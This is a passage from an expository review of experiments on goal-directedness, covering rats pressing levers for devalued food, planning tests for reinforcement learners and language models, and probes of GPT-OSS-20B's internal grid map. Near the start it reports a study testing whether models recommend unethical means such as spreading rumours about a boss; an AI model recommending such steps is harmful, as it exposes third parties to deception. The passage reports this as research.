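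In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with 669 multiple-choice questions on being helpful or harmless. For example, a model might advise someone with a headache to take a painkiller. To count as intending to help, it had to switch to another suitable answer when told that the person had already taken one. The largest models scored almost perfectly, and the smallest scored lowest. Fine-tuning made small models more likely to choose a helpful answer at first, but they still struggled to adapt to the new information, so their low scores partly reflect weak reasoning.

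The same problem affects the study's 915 scenarios about unethical means to an end. In one, a user wants a better job, and the model can advise them to discuss their ambitions or to spread rumours about their boss. A model counts as intending the unethical step if it recommends the rumours only when told that the boss's job is the only suitable one. No model did this consistently, but GPT-3.5 did it more often than GPT-4. GPT-4 is presumably better at reasoning, so the researchers conjecture that it scored lower because it was less tolerant of unethical behaviour. They acknowledge that the test measures both reasoning and tolerance, so a low score could mean that a model refused to recommend the rumours or that it didn't see how they would help.

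## Changing an outcome's value or a path: tests of habit and planning

Ward and colleagues' test guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still acts to bring it about. Psychologists have long run a related test on animals, in which they spoil a reward and check whether the animal still works for it.

### A lever and a spoiled reward

A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it eats. The rat then goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers food. It should now press less if it was pressing to get the food, but will keep pressing if this has become a habit.

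The lever must deliver no food during the test, because otherwise even a rat pressing out of habit would get the food that now disgusts it and learn to stop. Without that experience, to stop pressing the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that this lever produces this food, and that this food is now bad.

If a rat presses less, psychologists call it "goal-directed", meaning that its action depends on what it knows about the consequences and how much it currently values them. Goal-directedness in this sense differs from how fully the rat uses its abilities towards a goal, since a habitual rat may press as hard and fast as it can.

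Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats then became ill after eating the pellets, while others became ill in the same way at other times. The first group developed an aversion to the pellets and also pressed the lever less than the second group when it delivered nothing.

That experiment compared different rats, but later ones compare each animal with itself. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before one test they drank that flavour for 45 minutes, and before another they drank a different flavour. Mice with only brief training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. Weakness or slowness can't explain the difference, because it would affect a mouse in both tests. Fullness can't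 explain it either, because the mice drank similar amounts each time.

A rat can also choose between two levers that it has learned to press for different foods. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats ate their fill of one food and then had five minutes with both levers, neither of which delivered food. They pressed the lever for the food they had just eaten less than the other lever, whether or not they had received cocaine earlier in the study. The effect was large compared with the unexplained variation between rats (F(1,27) = 26.33) and would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments.

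*Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* turns this contrast into a score:

devaluation index = (V − D) / (V + D)

V is the number of presses on the lever for the food the rat still wants, and D is the number on the other lever. A rat that presses 60 and 20 times scores (60 − 20) ÷ (60 + 20), or 0.5. A weaker rat that presses 15 and 5 times also scores 0.5, and a rat that presses both levers equally scores 0. The index depends on how a rat divides its presses between the levers, not on how many it can make.

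The contrast doesn't remove every difference in ability, because the rat still has to know that the food has lost its value. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. Rats without that experience had presumably never learned that the pellets are less appealing on a fuller stomach.

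Experimenters can check whether an animal knows that a food has lost its value. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing a lever for a food that had been paired with illness, but they visited the food tray less often than rats whose food had not been. They evidently knew that the food was bad, so habit explains their pressing better than ignorance does.

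### New rewards and changed routes

Other tests change part of a familiar environment. Edward Tolman found that rats that had explored a maze without any reward could quickly find the shortest route to food once it appeared. He took this as evidence that they had learned a map of the maze. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) adapts several such tests into text. In one version, a lobby opens onto rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds $50.

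| Test | What changes | Best choice from the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | Room 2 |
| Reward revaluation | Room 5 now holds $100 | Room 1 |
| Transition revaluation | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | Room 1 |
| Shortcut | A new room 7 leads straight to room 6 | Room 7 |
| Detour | The usual door to room 6 no longer opens, but a new route runs through rooms 7 and 8 | Room 7 |

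In the revaluation tests, the agent learns of the change after being placed in room 3 or 4. Because it doesn't walk there from the lobby, it has to work out how the change affects its first choice.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward revaluation test for reinforcement learning agents. The environment has two end points, with rewards of 4 and 2. The agent first trains everywhere and learns to head for the 4. The researchers then cut that reward to 1 and confine the agent to a small area around it for further training. An agent that adapts should then head for the 2 from most of the environment, although it has had no new experience outside that area.

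The test checks the agent's ability in two ways. Wan and colleagues draw no conclusion about an agent that never did well on the original task. They can also let the agent train throughout the environment with the new rewards, which shows whether it can learn the new task at all.

They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which both learn a model of their environment from images and use it to choose actions. Neither adapted to the change. *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced an earlier version of the test, had found a similar weakness in the game-playing program MuZero.

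Wan and colleagues also compared three simpler planning methods on a grid. All three did about equally well on the original task, but only one adapted after the change. The other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, so a failure to adapt need not look like a habit. A method with no model of the environment did better than those two because it kept going to the spoiled reward and collected 1.

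PlaNet and DreamerV2 had trouble because of the store of past experiences they learn from. If the store is large, outdated experiences of the old reward interfere with the new ones, and if it is small, the agent forgets the rest of the environment, including the other reward. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) removed old experiences only near the new ones, and both agents then adapted almost perfectly. The agents were maximising reward both before and after this change, so their earlier failure was in learning. The ordinary versions still failed in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024).

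### The two-step task

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a test for signs of planning in a long series of choices. Suppose a mouse chooses between two tunnels. The left one leads to the kitchen 70% of the time and to the cellar 30%, and the right one has these probabilities reversed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives these as the usual probabilities. In either room, the mouse picks one of two cupboards that may contain cheese, and the chance of cheese in each cupboard slowly changes.

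One day the mouse takes the left tunnel, ends up in the cellar and finds cheese. A "model-free" mouse repeats whatever paid off, so it takes the left tunnel again. A "model-based" mouse uses what it knows about the tunnels and takes the right one, because that is more likely to lead back to the cellar.

Researchers often fit a formula that mixes the two, as in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026):

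value of a tunnel = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The parameter w ranges from 0, for purely model-free choices, to 1, for purely model-based ones. People usually show a mixture of the two. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3's choices looked model-based.

However, an agent can pass this test without explicit planning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a neural network with memory on many rounds of a two-step task, using a model-free algorithm that made rewarded choices more likely. The network's choices nevertheless showed the model-based pattern. It could have learned a rule such as "switch tunnels after finding cheese by the unusual route, and stay after finding it by the usual one", which requires remembering only the last round. It might instead have learned to plan internally. Researchers can't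 tell which from its choices alone and would have to look inside the network, as others have done with agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Language models on changed tasks

Momennejad and colleagues gave their tests to eight language models in 2023. GPT-4 scored 0.99 out of 1 on one-step routes but only 0.55 on three-step routes. It scored 0.67 on reward revaluation, 0.60 on transition revaluation, 0.56 on shortcuts and 0.55 on detours. In larger environments with clusters of rooms, it invented doors or went in loops, although it could list which rooms were connected. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that language models did not plan without special help, possibly because they lacked cognitive maps.

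These scores are weaker evidence about flexibility. GPT-4 scored just 0.58 when it had to find the most rewarding route and nothing had changed, so most of its difficulty was present before any change. The clearest exception was its score of 0.21 on a test in which a changed reward called for a new policy. The comparison is rough, because performance also depended heavily on the layout of the rooms. A year later, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) still found leading models near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition.

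Newer studies use practical tasks and compare each model's performance with and without a change. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, start with a task that an agent has completed on the command line. They find something the solution relied on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder, and change it without telling the agent or changing the goal. They keep the new task only if the old solution fails and another one works.

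On the easiest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% after the changes. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse after the changes (61.9% against 74.7%).

Singh and colleagues then told the models what had changed, but not what to do about it. They calculated how much of the lost performance this recovered:

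share recovered = (success when told − success when not told) / (original success − success when not told)

For example, if a model's success rate falls from 90% to 50% after a change but rises to 80% when it has information about the change, it has recovered 30 of the 40 lost points, or 75%. The actual average recovery was 71.7%. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to identify what had changed, and the rest from failing to adapt even with that information.

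Models that recognised the change did not always revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. More reasoning effort might have helped some models find the cause. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9% when its reasoning setting went from low to high, although Kimi-2.6 did worse on high than on medium.

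Models also seem able to learn to adapt. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks alone or on a mixture of ordinary and changed ones. Training on the mixture raised its success on unfamiliar changed tasks from 11.1% to 29.5%, while its success on the original tasks rose only from 56.9% to 59.8%.

Changes that produce no error message are especially hard for agents to handle. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which blocks some of the tools an agent could use to reach its goal, silent failures did the most harm. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), models recovered from silent failures 37% less often than from explicit errors. As model size increased, recovery also improved 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary performance.

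*STT-Arena* (2026) describes models that kept repeating their old plan after the situation had changed. This resembles habit in rats, but models that noticed a problem often misunderstood it, for instance treating a legal restriction as a technical fault. *CostBench* (2025) comes closer to revaluation, because prices can change partway through its travel-planning tasks. GPT-5 found exactly the right plan in just under 75% of the hardest tasks when prices were fixed, but in about 35% when they changed.

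### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by this kind of adaptation, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right without seeing the cheese. It moves the way it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse reaches it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 by heading right and 0.3 by heading left. These probabilities swap if the cheese is instead on the left 90% of the time, or if the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about either change should head left.

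A further change can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This suggests that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

A score on one fixed task can't provide this evidence. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

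Whether a system counts as an agent by this definition depends on where one draws its boundary. If a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat would keep working as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, which no longer change once training ends. A language model's weights are also usually fixed during use, but the model can still respond to a change described in its instructions.

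MacDermott, who worked on both *Discovering Agents* and MEG, later objected with other colleagues that *Discovering Agents* only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. Mice A, B and C might all learn to allow for the ice, and would then all count equally as agents. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that the researcher has to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". A situation that contains an agent when these labels are used can contain none when they are left out.

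To prove that their method identifies agents correctly, Kenton and colleagues assume, as Ward and colleagues do in their proof, that agents respond optimally to every change. A mouse that can't tell that the cheese has moved, or can't work out what to do about it, will keep heading right however much it wants the cheese. Adapting is therefore better evidence that an agent has a goal than failing to adapt is evidence that it lacks one.

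## A language model in a grid world: what its moves show

Showing an agent its whole environment rules out missing information as the reason it fails. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, which Okcu and colleagues also studied. The language model had to walk to a goal square on a grid, and it got a complete, up-to-date map before every move, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything.

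### Three hundred grids

The map is plain text, with one symbol per square for a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's position. The model is instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chooses up, down, left or right at each step. The grids are 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, with six wall densities ranging from 0 (an empty room) to 1 (a maze with only one route between any two squares).

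Arghal and colleagues made ten random grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all. They ran the model ten times on each grid because its choices are partly random. They stopped a run once it was one and a half times as long as the shortest route, to cut off cases where the model was stuck going back and forth.

The main score, per-action accuracy, is the share of optimal moves in a run, averaged over runs and grids:

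| Grid size | Accuracy | Wall density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

Accuracy also falls roughly linearly with distance from the goal, up to 20 steps. After controlling for grid size and density, though, distance affects accuracy only on the larger grids.

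These percentages are easy to misread. A model that keeps stepping towards the goal and back again scores 50% without getting any closer. The 66.6% in the mazes could mean that the model goes wrong on every third move, or that a third of its runs are perfect and it steps back and forth in the rest. Random moves also score higher in an empty room, where two of the four moves usually shorten the route, than in a maze, where only one does.

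Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's mix of choices in each square with an optimal policy that chooses each of the best moves equally often. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 in bits, and found that it grows with grid size and density. The divergence can be above zero even when every move is optimal. If up and right are equally good and the model always goes up, it loses no time but gets a divergence of 0.31. Dense grids have fewer such ties, however, so a preference among equally good moves can't explain why the divergence is larger there.

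We would expect a steady decline with difficulty from an agent that tries hard but has limited ability, like Mouse B, but also from a model that puts the same small effort into every move, since easy grids need less. Arghal and colleagues used the model's "low" reasoning setting because it otherwise would not finish reasoning on large, dense grids, even with room for 10,000 tokens. That suggests a real limit on its ability, but the scores still measure how it performs with little reasoning. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to measure ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with subtasks involving blocks.

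### The same grid turned round

A model that tends to go up and right regardless of the map will seem purposeful whenever the goal is in the upper right corner. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested nine language models on text grids and found a general tendency to go up or right. Because of this tendency, the weaker models got stuck in corners, sometimes for more than 100 moves.

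To check for such habits, Arghal and colleagues reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns (transposition), or swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave the puzzle equally hard, because the size, the density of walls and the length of the shortest route stay the same. An agent whose moves depend only on the route should do equally well on every version, whereas one biased towards moving up and right should do worse if the goal moves to the lower left. The changes also alter the text the model reads, in which squares side by side in the grid are neighbours but squares above and below each other are a whole row apart.

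Arghal and colleagues compared the 300 original grids with their altered versions using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean to one side. They found no significant difference for any of the four changes. For accuracy, the p-values ranged from 0.18 for swapping start and goal to 0.84 for rotation, so differences this large would be common even if the changes had no effect. They conclude that the model responds to the structure of the task rather than to incidental features of particular grids.

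A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference. With 300 pairs, the test would probably have detected a large overall effect, and the effect sizes were all about 0.1 or less, so any overall effect is likely to be small. A more serious problem is that a habit's effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model that favours going right is 90% accurate when the goal is on the right and 70% accurate when it is on the left, and half the grids are of each kind. Reflecting the grids swaps these accuracies. The average is 80% before and after, so the test detects no difference, even though the habit changes the accuracy on every grid.

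The test is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of habit unless the original grids favoured one direction. It would be better to check whether the model's accuracy on a grid changes more when the grid is reflected than when the model tries the same grid again.

The perfect accuracy in empty rooms is more convincing evidence, because a model that always went up and right could not have achieved it unless the goal was always in that direction. A weaker tendency to go up and right might still affect the model in mazes, where its choice of move is less certain. A model that moved at random would also pass the test with altered grids, so passing is evidence of goal-directedness only if the model also finds the goal.

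### A useful key and a useless one

Arghal and colleagues then added a key to the grid. In one version, a locked door blocks the way to the goal and the model has to fetch the key first. In another, there is a key but no door. In the third, two equally short routes lead to the goal and the key lies on one of them, and a matching grid without a key is used for comparison. They planned 100 runs of each of the first two versions and 100 pairs of runs of the third.

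| Grid | Reached the goal | Accuracy | Collected the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two routes, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

The model's perfect score with the locked door shows that it can make a detour to reach a later goal. It didn't have to work out that it needed the detour, because its instructions included the rule that it must get the key first if a door blocks the route.

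When the door was gone, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. The 75% is less striking than it looks because the sample is small (only about 3% of moves were non-optimal) and because about half of all random steps in an open area would bring the model closer to any given square.

On the grid with two routes, the model usually took the one with the key. This adds no steps, so even an agent that was fully directed at the goal could do it. To tell whether the model chose that route because of the key, we would need to know how often it took the same route without a key, since a habit such as setting off to the left could produce the same figure. Arghal and colleagues instead report that paired runs, one with the key and one without, shared on average 65.6% of the squares that either of them visited. They consider this low,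 but two runs on an identical grid can also differ, because the model's choices are partly random.

They also say that the preference for the key lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%. With at most 100 pairs, the gap is about four runs and could easily be chance. The model failed about a quarter of the time even without a key, so most of its failures on this grid had some other cause.

The useless key is more informative because fetching it can take extra steps. The model might have learned a goal of collecting keys, which competes with the goal in its instructions. It might associate keys with progress, because picking them up is usually right in games. Or it might make a mistake, such as assuming there is a door somewhere. The instructions make this mistake easier, since they stress that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door.

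A strong competing goal seems the least likely of these, because the model left the key behind in 83% of runs and nearly always reached the goal. A weak one is possible, and it would show mainly when acting on it added few or no steps. The model did collect the key far more often when it lay on a shortest route, but the grids also differed in other ways, and an association from games would produce much the same pattern.

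A few changes to the experiment could help separate the explanations. The model's instructions include a line stating whether it is carrying a key, and an experimenter could set this to "yes" from the start. This would be a version of Ward and colleagues' test, because a model that was fetching the key to open an imagined door would no longer have a reason to. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol and leaving out the explanation of keys and doors should remove any association learned from games. Making the detour longer would show how many extra steps the model will take to get the key.

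### When part of the grid is hidden

Arghal and colleagues had planned to repeat the basic tests on grids the model could only partly see. Walls blocked its view, it could see no more than three squares away, and any square it had seen stayed visible. In early trials, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it already knew about. A higher reasoning setting didn't help, and neither did letting the model reread its earlier reasoning. That reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from the current square and hardly ever about past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, behaved the same way, except that the researchers never saw it try to walk into a wall.

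A step towards a known dead end could mean that the model has lost track of what it saw, that it is bad at exploring, or that it isn't trying to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues could not tell inability from a lack of goal-directedness in such cases, so they left hidden grids for later work. They suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems and that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to mazes.

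Some language models can reach the goal without seeing the whole grid. In Sandfuchs and colleagues' study, the models knew where the goal was but could see only the 5 by 5 area around them and the squares they had already revealed. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B, reached the goal in every run on all three layouts, but they took long routes. On one layout where the shortest route has 25 steps, they averaged up to 48 and 52 steps, respectively. Arghal and colleagues' limit of one and a half times the shortest route would have stopped a run of that length before it reached the goal, although an agent that can't see the whole grid has to do some exploring.

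The two studies also differed in how much history they gave the models. Sandfuchs and colleagues gave only the current map and the one before it, because longer histories had led to confusion and loops. Arghal and colleagues gave the whole conversation, which may have made their models do worse.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Represented but Not Used* that GPT-OSS-20B still reached the goal in only 54.57% of runs on hidden 5 by 5 grids, and that it often chose a worse move when a probe could read the better one from its activations.

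Newer models also have trouble with some hidden mazes. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, Potapov (2026) gave models small text mazes where they discover walls by bumping into them, and where rivers and pits move them to squares they didn't choose. In a few runs on 5 by 4 mazes, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time, but 60% when it had to write notes before each move. The notes added no new information or reason to reach the exit, so without them the model was probably failing to keep track of what it had seen. It could also have been making too little effort, since writing notes makes the model do more work on every move.

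Models also stopped looking too early in *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), which asked ten models to identify handwritten digits by moving a small window over a hidden image. The models recognised digits well when they could see the whole image, but with the window they often answered long before they had used up their moves, much like the models that took too few measurements of their blocks. Using more moves did not guarantee a correct answer, so part of the difficulty was combining what they had seen through the window.

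The best recent result comes from a related test, ARC-AGI-3, in which players must work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the system preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. With that help, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

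Needless moves are therefore no longer typical of the best models, at least in games like these. The large gain from preserved reasoning suggests that GPT-6 Astra's lower score was mostly due to poor memory rather than weak goal-directedness. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't directly retest the hidden grids because, as Potapov points out, players of such games can see most of what matters. The memory explanation also doesn't fit GPT-OSS-20B, which kept backtracking even with its earlier reasoning in its context.

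## The same language model: what its internal map shows

A goal-directed model can still make a wrong move if its internal representation of the goal's location is wrong. Arghal and colleagues examined how many of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves could come from such errors. They trained probes to reconstruct each grid from the model's activations, then checked whether the wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. They call the reconstruction a cognitive map, borrowing Tolman's term, and treat it as the model's belief about the grid.

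### Reading a grid from activations

In the text version of the grid, each square is a single token. Three formatting tokens follow the grid and mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any information about a particular grid in their activations must come from the model's processing of the earlier text.

Arghal and colleagues recorded the activations at these three tokens just before the model began to reason. Each token's activations consist of 2,880 numbers per layer. They compared three layers and mainly used layer 15, which gave the most accurate maps. On 11 by 11 grids, the layer 15 maps had the right contents for 75% of squares, compared with 71% for layer 7 and 70% for layer 23.

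The probe takes these activations and the column and row of one square, and classifies the square as agent, goal, wall, open space or outside the grid. The last class lets one probe handle grids of every size. To map a new 11 by 11 grid, the researchers keep the activations the same and run the probe 121 times, once for each pair of coordinates.

Arghal and colleagues tried a linear probe, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the inputs, and a non-linear probe, a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units that can respond to combinations of inputs. On 11 by 11 grids, the non-linear probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly and the linear probe 39.1%. (Their conference slides give 74.7% and 31.6% for this size.) They take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

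However, the design of the linear probe could explain the gap by itself. Its score for "wall" has this form:

wall score = (weights × activations) + a × column + b × row + constant

Within a grid, the activations add the same amount to the wall score at every square, so only the coordinates can make the score differ between squares. The coordinate weights, a and b, are the same for every grid, so if moving one column to the right raises the score for "wall" relative to "open space" in one grid, it does so in all of them. This probe therefore could not reproduce scattered walls even if the model stored the whole grid perfectly in linear form. The non-linear probe can combine activations and coordinates, for example by responding only when the activations indicate a goal in row 3 and the square is also in row 3.

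A fairer comparison would train a separate linear probe for each square. Arghal and colleagues also trained linear and non-linear probes to read the distance to the goal, which doesn't involve coordinates, and the two did about equally well. Before the model reasoned, the linear probe was off by 3.4 steps on average and the non-linear one by 3.2. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites evidence that small networks trained on mazes encode the connections between squares linearly. The linear probe's low score on the map doesn't settle whether GPT-OSS-20B does the same.

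Flexible probes have a different weakness. They can learn a task themselves instead of reading the answer from the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang trained a second probe on random labels, which only the probe itself could have learned (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). The more accurate the real probe is compared with this control, the more we can infer about the network from its accuracy. For the grids, a useful control would be a probe given activations from a different grid of the same size and wall density. It could learn where walls usually are, but nothing about the grid in question.

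### Blurred positions and missing walls

The map shows roughly where the agent and the goal are, but it puts each of them in several squares at once. On 15 by 15 grids, the probe labels the true goal square as "goal" 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares with that label contain the goal. The probe therefore labels about 12 squares per grid as "goal", and they are on average 2.3 steps from the real one. When Arghal and colleagues took only the most likely square, it was the goal 80% of the time on the smallest grids and 20% on the largest. A random guess on the largest grids would be right less than 1% of the time, so the activations do contain information about where the goal is.

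The probe misses 17% to 33% of walls, depending on grid size. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model has a coarse map that keeps the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but not the details of the walls.

At least some of the blur comes from the probe. When the researchers trained a separate probe for each grid size, the share of "agent" labels that were correct on 7 by 7 grids rose from 20% to 81%, and the share for the goal rose from 30% to 79%. The activations evidently encoded positions more precisely than the general probe showed. The researchers still used the general probe for their main analysis because it works on any grid and the separate probes missed the agent and the goal more often on larger grids.

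The choice of training examples may add to the blur. The example commands in Arghal and colleagues' published code balance the classes, so that rare classes such as "goal" appear in training about as often as common ones. A probe trained this way will tend to label a square "goal" when the evidence is unclear, although each grid has only one goal.

The map becomes less accurate after the model has reasoned. On 11 by 11 grids, overall accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. The probe finds the agent's square 55% of the time, down from 85%, and the goal's square 56% of the time, down from 83%. Okcu and colleagues also found that positions decoded from this model became much less precise after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the activations shift from describing the surroundings to selecting the next move. The model still has access to the grid in its prompt, but once it has chosen to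 move up, for example, the last few tokens before its answer no longer need to encode the goal's position.

### Judging moves by the map

Arghal and colleagues then judged the model's moves by the decoded map. At each step, they took the most likely squares for the agent and the goal and worked out the shortest routes between them on that map. A move is right by the map if it follows one of these routes. For example, if the goal is directly above the agent but the map places it above and to the left, a step to the left is right by the map even though it is wrong on the real grid. The recovery rate is the share of moves wrong on the real grid that are right by the map.

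| Grids | Right on the real grid | Right by the map | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Wall density 0 | 100% | 94.6% | – |
| Wall density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Wall density 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Wall density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
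| Wall density 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Wall density 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were correct according to the map, and the recovery rate was 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, particularly on small to medium grids with few walls. The results for wall density fit this pattern, but the results for grid size don't, because the two smallest sizes have the lowest recovery rates. Those two rates are also based on few mistakes, since fewer than 5% of moves on these grids were wrong.

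The model's moves fit the decoded map worse than the real grid at every size, and at every density except 0.4. If the model were acting on the map, its moves should fit the map better. On average, about 87 of every 100 moves are right on the real grid. Judged against the map, roughly 8 of the 13 wrong moves become right, but about 12 of the 87 right moves become wrong, which leaves about 83 right.

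Arghal and colleagues offer the reasonable explanation that choosing a single square each for the agent and the goal discards the blur in the map. Timing may also matter. The probe reads the activations before the model reasons. While reasoning, the model can refer back to the grid in its prompt, so it may correct an early mistake before it moves.

The paper also reports that moves were right on both the real grid and the map 84% of the time on average. This can't be a share of all moves, because the figure for 7 by 7 grids is 91.5%, and only 90.1% of moves on those grids were right by the map. It may be the share of moves right on the real grid that were also right by the map, which would roughly agree with the count above (75 out of 87).

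*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a study of language models playing repeated games, gives an example of clearer evidence. It decoded what a model expected its opponent to do and calculated the best reply. For Llama 3.1 70B, playing these replies would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's actual play, so the model had useful information that it was not using well. In the grids, the decoded map is a worse guide than the model's own moves, so a similar comparison can't show where the wrong moves come from.

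### How many mistakes would any wrong map excuse?

The recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong moves would be right on an unrelated map. In an empty room, a given wrong move would be right a little under half the time on a map that placed the agent and the goal at random. This would probably happen less often in a maze, where only one move from each square is right. Chance alone could therefore explain why the recovery rate in the table falls as walls are added.

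The rates of 88.4% and 82.4% are well above one half, but walls missing from the decoded map could account for some of the difference. If the model heads straight for the goal when a wall further along makes that route longer, the move is wrong on the real grid but right on any map that leaves out the wall. The recovery rate would be the same whether the model overlooked the wall or registered it in a form that the probe can't read.

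An appendix to the paper gives the reverse rate, for moves that are right on the real grid but wrong according to the map. This helps judge how well the map fits overall, but the 57.9% still has no baseline because the reverse rate doesn't show what a shuffled or displaced map would recover.

The probe could also produce a high recovery rate by detecting the model's intended move. In training, the goal usually lies in the direction the model is about to go. If the activations show that the model leans towards "left", the probe can use this to place the goal further left, which makes the move look correct on the map. But the model might lean left out of habit, without any mistaken belief about the goal.

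Even a mistake about the grid doesn't rule out a lack of effort. The prompt gives the exact position of every wall, so a model with the wrong picture may have been unable to read the grid properly, or it may have read it carelessly. The same problem arose with the models that measured each block once and then built a poor tower. Arghal and colleagues contrast inaccurate representations with a lack of goal-directedness, but a lack of goal-directedness can cause inaccurate representations. In their plain-language summary, they claim only that many poor choices are consistent with a mistaken internal picture, which the results do support.

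### Several possible goals at once

To account for the blur, Arghal and colleagues also judged moves by the 3, 5 and 10 most likely positions of the agent and the goal. More of the model's moves then counted as right, and the researchers conclude that the maps explain its behaviour better with this uncertainty included.

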